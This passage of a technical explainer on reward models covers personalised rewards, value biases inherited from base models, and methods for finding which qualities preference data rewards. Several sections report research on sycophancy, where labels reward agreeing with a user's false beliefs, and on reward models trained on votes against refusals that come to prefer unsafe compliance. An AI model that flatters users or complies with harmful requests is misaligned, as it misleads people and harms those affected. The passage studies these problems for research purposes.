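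Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the training by including ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, their model was still weak at telling contested pairs from others, but it scored 62% on the measure where Bradley-Terry models had scored below 50%, and its pairwise accuracy was no worse. A distribution also doesn't identify who holds which view, so, as *PRISM-X* (2026) points out, it can't be used to adapt a response to an individual.

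### Shared base rewards with personal weights

A separate reward model for every user would need thousands of comparisons from each. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, avoid this by having all users share a few base rewards, which each user weights differently:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Here φ_1 to φ_J are the base rewards and the λs are user i's weights. Suppose one response has base rewards of 2 and 0, and another has 0 and 1. A user with weights 1 and 0.5 scores them 2 and 0.5, so prefers the first with 82% probability. A user with weights 0.2 and 1.5 scores them 0.4 and 1.5, so the probability of preferring the first is 25%.

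Training starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and the users' choices in the cells. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. These patterns serve as first guesses for the weights and base rewards, and the developers then adjust both to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights. A new user answers 10 to 20 questions, each chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty about their weights. The base rewards stay fixed, so logistic regression can find the weights from these answers. The language model can then use the personal score while generating responses, without retraining. In a test, real users preferred these responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

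The base rewards don't necessarily correspond to qualities anyone could name. Different sets of base rewards can give exactly the same predictions if the weights are changed to match. The method assumes that a new user's taste is a mixture of the patterns in the training data. If nobody in that data wanted religious consolation, no set of weights will produce a preference for it.

### Conditioning on a group

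The reward model can instead take a description of the user as part of its input. Developers record each annotator's group or profile, add it to the prompt during training, and add the new user's description when scoring responses. In the example with A, B and C, if the description showed which of the two camps a person was in, the model could rank A first for one camp and B first for the other.

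Adding the description only at the scoring stage does little to help. Elle tried three ways of telling existing reward models which group to represent, and in most cases they matched the group's opinions better without the instruction. She did not test conditioning during training, so that may still work. But individual tastes are hard for reward models to predict in general. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat one from the same family with 20 billion.

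Groups also represent individuals only roughly. For example, PRISM participants who all asked whether God exists had different preferences. Within each group, the reward model still merges the preferences of people who disagree by average win rate. Smaller groups reduce this problem but leave fewer comparisons to learn from.

### The case for and against a single score

Developers can train a reward model to give a single score without recording who chose what, questioning new users or collecting sensitive information about their religion or politics. A single score also suits qualities that people judge by a shared standard. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a chatbot sharing their values at only 54 on average, and their ratings varied widely. If an annotator prefers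 a false answer because it sounds confident, a personal reward model should not cater to that preference.

Personal scores could make that kind of mistake worse. If a user regularly picks answers that agree with them, the weights fitted to those choices will reward agreement, even with false beliefs. A single score can also reward flattery, but a claim that pleases one user may annoy other annotators, which limits how closely the score can match any one person's preferences. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or other people's, and question whether developers should follow every preference.

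The main argument against a single score is that someone still decides whose preferences count, usually by choosing the annotators. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting random groups of participants pick one language model for everyone. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that did slightly better with the US population as a whole but worse with non-white participants.

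Length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement. Personal weights make sense for these, because giving one user shorter answers doesn't harm other users. They make much less sense for whether a medical dose is correct, where it is better to average over annotators or ask better-informed ones. Ordinary comparisons don't separate style from correctness, so a system that learns personal weights from them may personalise both.

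## What the pretrained language model contributes

A reward model can score an essay, a proof or a recipe after training on labels that hold only kilobytes of information, because it starts from a language model, called the base model, that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text. Predicting the next line of a proof is easier when the network's hidden state reflects whether the earlier steps were correct, and predicting the next line of a letter is easier when it reflects the letter's tone. Training on preferences mostly selects among these representations and changes how much each one affects the score.

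### The score as a weighted sum

The final layer shows this most directly. Written out, its weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, h_1 to h_n, is

r(x, y) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_n h_n

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, n is 4,096. Tens of thousands of labels can go a long way towards setting 4,096 weights.

Suppose, to keep it simple, that the hidden state contains just three features, and that two reward models weight them differently:

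| Feature | Value for response A | Value for response B | Weight in first model | Weight in second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Politeness | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |

The first model scores A at 2.9 and B at 1.7, which gives A a 77% chance of winning. The second scores A at 1.7 and B at 2.9, so A's chance is 23%. Both models have the same information about the two responses. In a real hidden state, a quality such as correctness is usually spread over many numbers, but a weighted sum can pick out a combination of numbers as easily as a single one.

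*BiasReducer* (2026) shows how much depends on these weights. It uses a technique related to the sparse autoencoder to find the directions in the hidden state that correspond to attributes such as length and confidence, then edits only the final layer so that the score depends less on them. Across five reward models, one version improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, the hidden state must already have contained the information needed for the better judgments.

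Reweighting is still a simplification, because developers normally train the rest of the network too, which changes the features. But if it is roughly right, labels from one narrow subject should produce a reward model that also works on others. *WorldPM* tests this with one 7-billion-parameter model trained on votes from all of StackExchange and another trained only on votes from its mathematics board. The first matched 62.8% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena and the second 62.9%. On RewardBench they scored 84.4% and 83.3%. A third model, trained on votes from Reddit, scored only 55.1% and 77.0%, although Reddit covers far more subjects. The results seem to have depended more on what voters rewarded than on the subjects they discussed.

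### How much the choice of base model matters

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) asked whether this was a good default. They trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, as reward models on HelpSteer2. The best base model in each size range beat the Llama model of similar size by a relative 3 to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did so consistently.

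Predicting which base model will work best is harder. Scores on many standard tests had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the quality of the resulting reward model. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. But the top models on any one test often did not make the best reward models. A formula combining the number of parameters with scores on two coding tests, a toxic language test and an instruction-following test was better at picking out the top five to ten.

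Ahrabian and colleagues also compared different versions of a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Starting point | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers (Tülu 3) | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Meta's own chat version | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

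Every reward model was trained on the same preference data, which were enough for ordinary chat whatever the starting model. On the hard chat pairs, where one response has a subtle flaw, the reward model built from the pretrained-only version did little better than guessing. So a small set of labels can produce a good judge only if earlier training has made the relevant distinctions easy to use, and much of that comes from fine-tuning on example answers. Tülu 3's later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, lowered the result by 3 to 5%.

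### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

A base model can also pass on tendencies that nobody asked for. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search as a way to look for them. The researchers give the reward model a prompt that calls for a very short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then score each token in the model's vocabulary as the complete response, which takes about 128,000 runs for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer without any sampling, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code as well as words.

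They applied the method to ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four were based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one based on Llama to "freedom".

When the ten reward models ranked answers that were names of things, people and concepts, any two models put a random pair in the same order about 78% of the time on average (a rank correlation of 0.55). The researchers also compared these rankings with 1.8 million choices by visitors to EloEverything, a website where people vote on which of two items ranks higher. The models' order matched the visitors' for about 65% of pairs. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. However, the visitors aren't a representative sample of the public,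 and they saw pictures alongside the names.

More common words also tended to score higher, even as answers to "the worst thing ever". For that prompt, the effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models after adjusting for how positive or negative each word is. Christian and colleagues suspect the effect is left over from the base model, which was originally trained to estimate how likely each word is. Other patterns probably come from the preference data. Several models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", possibly because these words appear disproportionately often in responses that annotators rejected as harmful.

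Among the ten models, the base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how closely pairs of models agree. It added little once the analysis also included the models' positions on RewardBench. Its coefficient was then 0.05, compared with 0.69 for RewardBench position, and was not significant at the 5% level. The two factors are hard to separate with ten models, because three of the four Gemma models were also the three highest ranked.

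### Agency, communion and the base model

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" systematically, using the same ten reward models and expanding the prompts to 54. Half the prompts asked for the best thing, with variations such as "the greatest thing of all time", and half for the worst. To measure values, they used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of concern: agency, which covers individual goals (with words like "success" and "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships (with words like "friends" and "love").

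When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

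A second dictionary covered five moral concerns. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt. A model that valued authority more should rank words about it lower as answers to "the worst thing ever", so these three differences may reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly rather than a difference in values.

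Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the 54 prompts. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so it existed before the models were trained on preferences.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right, using the implicit reward from Direct Preference Optimization. With Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the policy, this is log q − log p, up to scale and a constant, where p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give a token. The trouble is that this number can be huge for tokens neither model would ever write. To avoid this, they weighted it by the average probability:

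weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

A token whose probability rises from 0.0000001 to 0.00001 has a log difference of 4.6 but a weighted score of only 0.00002. One that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log difference of 1.4 and a weighted score of 0.35. To test the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those words had the ten highest scores.

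In the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token. A formatting symbol had the lowest score, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Whether more preference data removes the difference

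Publicly available reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept the preference data and all training settings the same for both. They trained one reward model from each base on the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

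During the Skywork run, the researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on it. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies, as the Gemma model ranked agency words such as "choice" higher and the Llama model ranked communion words such as "families" higher. After about a third of the training, the rankings settled and some of the gap remained. According to Christian and colleagues, Murthy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models during RLHF, where differences between base models shrank but did not disappear.

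The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. Overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, which is more than many public preference datasets contain. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Its gap with the others did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained even after training on about 100,000 pairs.

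Christian and colleagues also checked a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another team had trained on over 630,000 pairs, and again found a striking gap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its other tendencies too. The controlled runs could have a similar problem, since they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training every weight might close the gap with less data.

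The most obvious limitation is that people rarely ask chatbots for one-word answers. Christian and colleagues reply that the results held across 54 prompts, and that the 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer answers. That paper used an algorithm that starts from a string of placeholders and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. But its two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based model, so they cannot show whether the contrast with Llama holds in longer answers. Christian and colleagues also did not train a policy on any of these scores, and it is unclear how much a bias toward "Freedom" affects which of two explanations of a tax form scores higher.

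The researchers tested few kinds of values and few base models. They point to the five moral concerns and to Qwen as signs that the effect is broader, and call for a wider survey. They trained only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, but report that the difference also appears in reward models of up to 27 billion parameters and language models of up to 70 billion. The bias is therefore probably not limited to small models, though this doesn't show how much preference data a large model would need to lose it.

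### Larger models and more data

If a reward model gets most of its abilities from its base model, a larger base should make it a better judge. *WorldPM* compared models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and found that extra data helped on questions with well-defined answers but not on subjective ones. This indicates that the benefit of size also depends on what the model has to judge.

On answers that contained planted errors or missed the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On the six tests that used questions with a known correct answer, in areas such as mathematics, coding and science, only the largest model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none. A network probably can't learn to reward correct answers to difficult science questions if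 it has no representation of which answers are correct.

On the subjective tests, which used the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4, the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion one. The researchers attribute part of this to style. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the people and AI models that labelled the tests favoured longer answers. After a statistical adjustment for style, the 72-billion model did better than the 7-billion one on the human-labelled tests. More training data still brought no improvement, which the researchers leave as an open question.

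They then fine-tuned new reward models on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, starting either from an ordinary language model or from one that had first learned from the StackExchange votes. The accuracies below, in per cent, are adjusted for style:

| Test | 7B | 7B after forum votes | 72B | 72B after forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
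| General knowledge | 63.6 | 66.5 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | 71.0 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Coding | 72.2 | 73.6 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Off-topic or flawed answers | 78.9 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 89.8 |

Without the forum votes, a base model ten times larger scored 6.6 points higher than the smaller one on general knowledge and 1.5 points higher on people's choices, but slightly lower on mathematics and coding. With the votes, the larger model scored higher on every test. One explanation is that 7,000 labels were too few to pick out what the larger model represents about mathematics and code. The votes helped less when fine-tuning used more data. They raised the larger model's mathematics score by 7.2 points with 7,000 comparisons and by 3.7 points with 800,000.

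Larger models can do better on matters of taste when the taste is consistent. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. These judges are language models that read two stories and write a verdict, whereas reward models return a score. Their training labels came from a single 32-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict agreed with the large judge on 60.0% of pairs before training and 83.2% after training on about 21,000 labelled pairs. In this case, the labels added a great deal to the base model's default judgments.

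Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. Among judges that give a verdict without reasoning first, policies trained with larger ones wrote higher-rated stories, even when the judge was larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. The effect of size was less regular for judges that reason first. At every size, these judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than the judges that don't, but the policies trained with them had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. All these ratings came from the same 32-billion-parameter judge, not from people. Size may have helped here, but not on the subjective tests in *WorldPM*, because the smaller judges had to learn a single fixed set of preferences, whereas the labels in Chatbot Arena come from many people who want different things.

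## Which qualities preference data rewards

Suppose developers collect 100 preference pairs in which one response is more accurate than the other. Annotators pick the accurate response 90% of the time and pay no attention to length. But accurate answers often need more words, so in 80 of the pairs the accurate response is also the longer one. A rule that always picks the longer response then matches 74 of the 100 labels:

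| Type of pair | Pairs | Labels that match the accurate response | Labels that match the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate response is longer | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Accurate response is shorter | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 74 |

Length is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the annotators' choices although none of them wanted a longer answer. The length rule's pairwise accuracy of 74% would look respectable, since InstructGPT's reward model reached about 72%. The rule does badly only on the 20 pairs where the longer answer is less accurate, getting 18 of those labels wrong. If the developers had collected only the other 80 pairs, the length rule and the accuracy rule would match the same labels, and no analysis of those pairs could tell the two rules apart.

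To find out what a dataset rewards, researchers have to look at several features together and check how often they conflict. They can do this with the labels alone, before training a reward model.

### Weighing features from a list

The simplest approach is to list features that might matter, record which response in each pair has more of each, and fit a weight to every feature. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Claude 2 suggested candidate features. GPT-4 then compared the responses in each pair on 23 of them, such as which one was more truthful, more polite or more concise. The researchers fitted the formula

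P(A chosen over B) = σ(α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + … + α_23 φ_23)

where φ_i is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, and α_i is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score margin made up of 23 verdicts. It predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

No single feature moved the predicted chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. It stayed near the top when the researchers repeatedly left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. So the labels reward both telling the truth and agreeing with the user, which conflict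 whenever the user is wrong. The figure for agreement combines agreement with views the user stated and agreement with views the user implied, because the regression couldn't separate the two reliably. Combining them makes agreement look somewhat stronger relative to the features measured individually.

The opening example shows why it helps to fit the features together. A regression with length as the only feature gives it a weight of 1.05, because σ(1.05) = 0.74. When accuracy is added, the weight of length falls to 0 and the weight of accuracy is 2.20, because σ(2.20) = 0.9.

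However, this works only if the measure of accuracy is good. Suppose an AI judge is wrong about which response is more accurate in 20% of pairs, regardless of length. When the response it judges more accurate is also the longer one, annotators pick that response 85% of the time. When it is the shorter one, they pick it half the time. The regression then gives accuracy and length the same weight, 0.88, although the annotators don't care about length.

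Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand, found similar results with Claude 2 as the judge, and considered the remaining errors unimportant because the dataset was large. But a larger dataset only makes the 0.88 estimate more precise; it doesn't correct for those errors. Truthfulness was probably among the hardest features for a 2023 model to judge, so the regression may underestimate its weight and attribute some of its effect to features that tend to accompany it.

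### Finding features without a list

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives features from the responses themselves, so it isn't limited to qualities that researchers think to list. An embedding model turns each response in a pair into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's shows how the two differ. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.

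A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, then describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its labels don't correlate with the feature's activity, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

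Only this last step uses the labels. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that vary between the two responses in a pair, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict the annotators' choices.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the preferences a dataset can measure depend on where its responses come from. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote responses meant to be diverse, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Developers can check how responses differ before paying for any labels.

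The researchers analysed English conversations from seven datasets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The results therefore concern tone, content and format much more than accuracy. The table gives some of the largest effects, in percentage points of win rate:

| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
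|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusals (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps rather than advice on mindset (+17) | Emphasis on environmental sustainability (−34) |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice rather than clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |

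Annotators in every dataset preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences varied by dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF annotators marked down responses that complied with violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena users marked down refusals. Developers often pool such datasets, and the Bradley-Terry loss then merges the opposing preferences as it merges those of disagreeing annotators.

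Annotators probably rejected responses that promoted sustainability because the advice was off topic. One user asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes to protect the environment. Another wanted help building a website and got advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these labels could learn to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it.

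### Votes against refusals

The largest effect the researchers found in Chatbot Arena was users' preference against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the latter. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost more often, even after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

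Movva and colleagues then tested whether these labels affect reward models. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the original and the edited data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original data to 46.2% with the edited data. The other scores, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

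This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the labels and got a different result. The original score of 8.9% is far below chance, so the first reward model had learned to prefer unsafe responses fairly consistently. Changing a relatively small number of labels raised the score, although the edited model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

Some votes against refusals may be good labels. The feature occurs in 16% of pairs, but the researchers confirmed the pattern only in those where it is strongest. Where it is weaker, users may have been reasonably annoyed that a chatbot refused a harmless request. Swapping all the labels could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

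### How complete the explanation is

The features explain some datasets much better than others. Movva and colleagues compared them with a fine-tuned reward model by AUC, the chance that a method rates response A as more likely to win in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that response B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Chatbot Arena, but only 30% in HH-RLHF.

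Sharma and colleagues' 23 features did almost as well as a large reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. One likely reason for the difference from the sparse autoencoder's result is that GPT-4 read the prompt and could judge whether a response was relevant or agreed with the user, whereas the sparse autoencoder used only the responses. Adding information about how the prompt and response relate did improve embedding-based predictions for HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674.

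The researchers also compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore resemble what people mention when they explain a choice. But people in Wu's swapping experiment readily justified choices they had never made, so the matches are weaker evidence of why the annotators chose as they did.

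### Principles for an AI judge

A third method describes the dataset as a list of written principles. In constitutional AI, an AI model judges responses by such a list, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by starting from the judgments and looking for a constitution that would reproduce them.

A language model sees one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. An AI judge then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, stating which response fits the principle better or that the principle isn't relevant. The algorithm drops principles that get more labels wrong than right or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. The best few become the constitution.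 The researchers test it by having an AI judge follow it to label new pairs, then counting how often the judge agrees with the annotators.

This count can be misleading if the judge would have agreed with the annotators anyway. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people each labelled, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues also reversed all the labels, so that the judge could succeed only by following principles that contradicted its default preferences. They used half the pairs to write the constitution and the other half to test it. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 34% without the constitution to 61% with it.

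That is a real improvement, but simply reversing the judge's verdicts would have done better. A judge that agrees with 34% of the reversed labels disagrees with the other 66%, ignoring ties, so its reversed verdicts would match 66%. The algorithm evidently lost some of GPT-4o's information about the annotators' preferences when reducing it to a short list. The result also depends on the judge, since GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance in a smaller version of the test, using constitutions that worked for GPT-4o.

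A principle can reproduce the labels even if annotators didn't follow it. In the opening example, "select the longer response" would match 74% of labels and easily pass the filter. Several quite different constitutions can also fit the same data equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that an undesirable principle with high agreement is worrying even if nobody used it deliberately, because a reward model trained on the labels may learn it.

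They used the method to look for such principles in three datasets. From 400 candidates, they picked out by hand those that looked like biases and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often the labels agreed with a principle where it applied, with the share of pairs to which it applied in brackets:

| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
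| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| contains redundant information | 45% (7%) | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |

Longer responses won slightly more than half the time, but responses with redundant information usually lost. Annotators therefore don't seem to value length itself. They may like the additional content, or they may not notice padding unless it is obvious.

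The evidence that annotators prefer a definitive stance is weaker than the percentages make it look. In AlpacaEval, the principle applied to only about 70 pairs, so 59% could easily be chance. The Chatbot Arena result is much more reliable because it is based on nearly 600 pairs. PRISM annotators showed no such preference across more than 2,000 relevant pairs. This is consistent with Movva and colleagues' finding that asserting definitive opinions lowered a response's win rate by 8 points in the same dataset. People who chose to discuss abortion or religion probably wanted something different from a chatbot than people who asked for practical advice.

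Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features or principles per dataset. 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles, after adjusting for length and for the other items on the same list. The ten principles for Chatbot Arena tended to be general, such as rewarding creative and clear answers, and none mentioned unsafe responses or formatting. Some principles still added information when the researchers combined the lists, and for one safety dataset they added more than the features did. The sparse autoencoder is probably better for finding a specific problem in a dataset, while a constitution is easier to edit and give to an AI judge.

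### Answers that only seem accurate

None of these methods can reliably show whether annotators reward accuracy itself, because annotators can reward only the accuracy they perceive, and a wrong answer can look accurate. Findeis and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who observed that annotators sometimes favour assertive responses over truthful ones, and Wu and Aji (2023), who observed a similar bias towards grammatical correctness.

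In newer analyses of preference data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, and giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 on Reddit. These results are consistent with annotators wrongly favoring confident answers, but they don't prove it, because preferring a confident answer isn't a mistake if the answer is right. Someone who asks when to plant tomatoes has little use for a response that only explains why it is hard to say. To show that annotators make errors, researchers need pairs in which they know which response is false.

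Sharma and colleagues built pairs of responses from 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained why the claim was wrong. The other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

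Annotators generally preferred the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers graded difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. "Coronavirus was caused by 5G" was among the easiest. The claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational was among the hardest (√2 × √2 = 2 is a counterexample). Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human choices, scored the false response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

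The crowdworkers weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions, so flattery is an unlikely explanation for their choices. They probably couldn't tell which response was right. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary preference data, where nobody has picked the most persuasive of thousands of false answers. The researchers call their dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of the misconceptions may turn out to be true.

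A small calculation shows how a preference for confidence can turn into a preference for errors. Suppose one response contains an error, which an annotator notices with probability d. An annotator who notices it picks the other response. One who doesn't picks the response with the error with probability c, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Then

P(accurate response chosen) = 1 − c(1 − d)

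Suppose annotators always choose the accurate response when they notice the error in the other one, but choose the inaccurate response 60% of the time when they miss it. If they notice the error 70% of the time, they choose the accurate response 82% of the time. If they notice it only 10% of the time, that falls to 46%. The labels favour the inaccurate response whenever annotators notice the error less than about 17% of the time. Taking a majority vote of five independent annotators raises the 82% to 96% but lowers the 46% to 43%, so adding annotators helps only if each one is more likely than not to choose the accurate response.

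### When experts or more time would help

Expertise and extra time both raise d, the chance that an annotator notices an error. They should help most with errors that are easy to miss but possible to check. A mathematician would spot the claim about irrational numbers at once, and most other people could find a counterexample in ten minutes with a search engine. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that go beyond unaided non-expert judgments. But they didn't test experts or give some crowdworkers more time than others, so their experiment can't show how much either would help.

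*WorldPM* reports that votes from StackExchange's mathematics board trained a better reward model than votes from Reddit. People who vote on a mathematics forum presumably know more about the questions than the average crowdworker, and they can take as long as they like. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sites differ in many other ways, including what their users consider a good answer.

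Using expert annotators doesn't remove preferences that aren't mistakes. The Chatbot Arena users who voted against refusals could see which response was a refusal. An expert may also like numbered lists and be just as irritated by an outfit recommendation that turns into a lecture on sustainability. Developers who don't want the reward model to learn these preferences need to change the instructions or the labels, because more careful annotators would express the same preferences more consistently.

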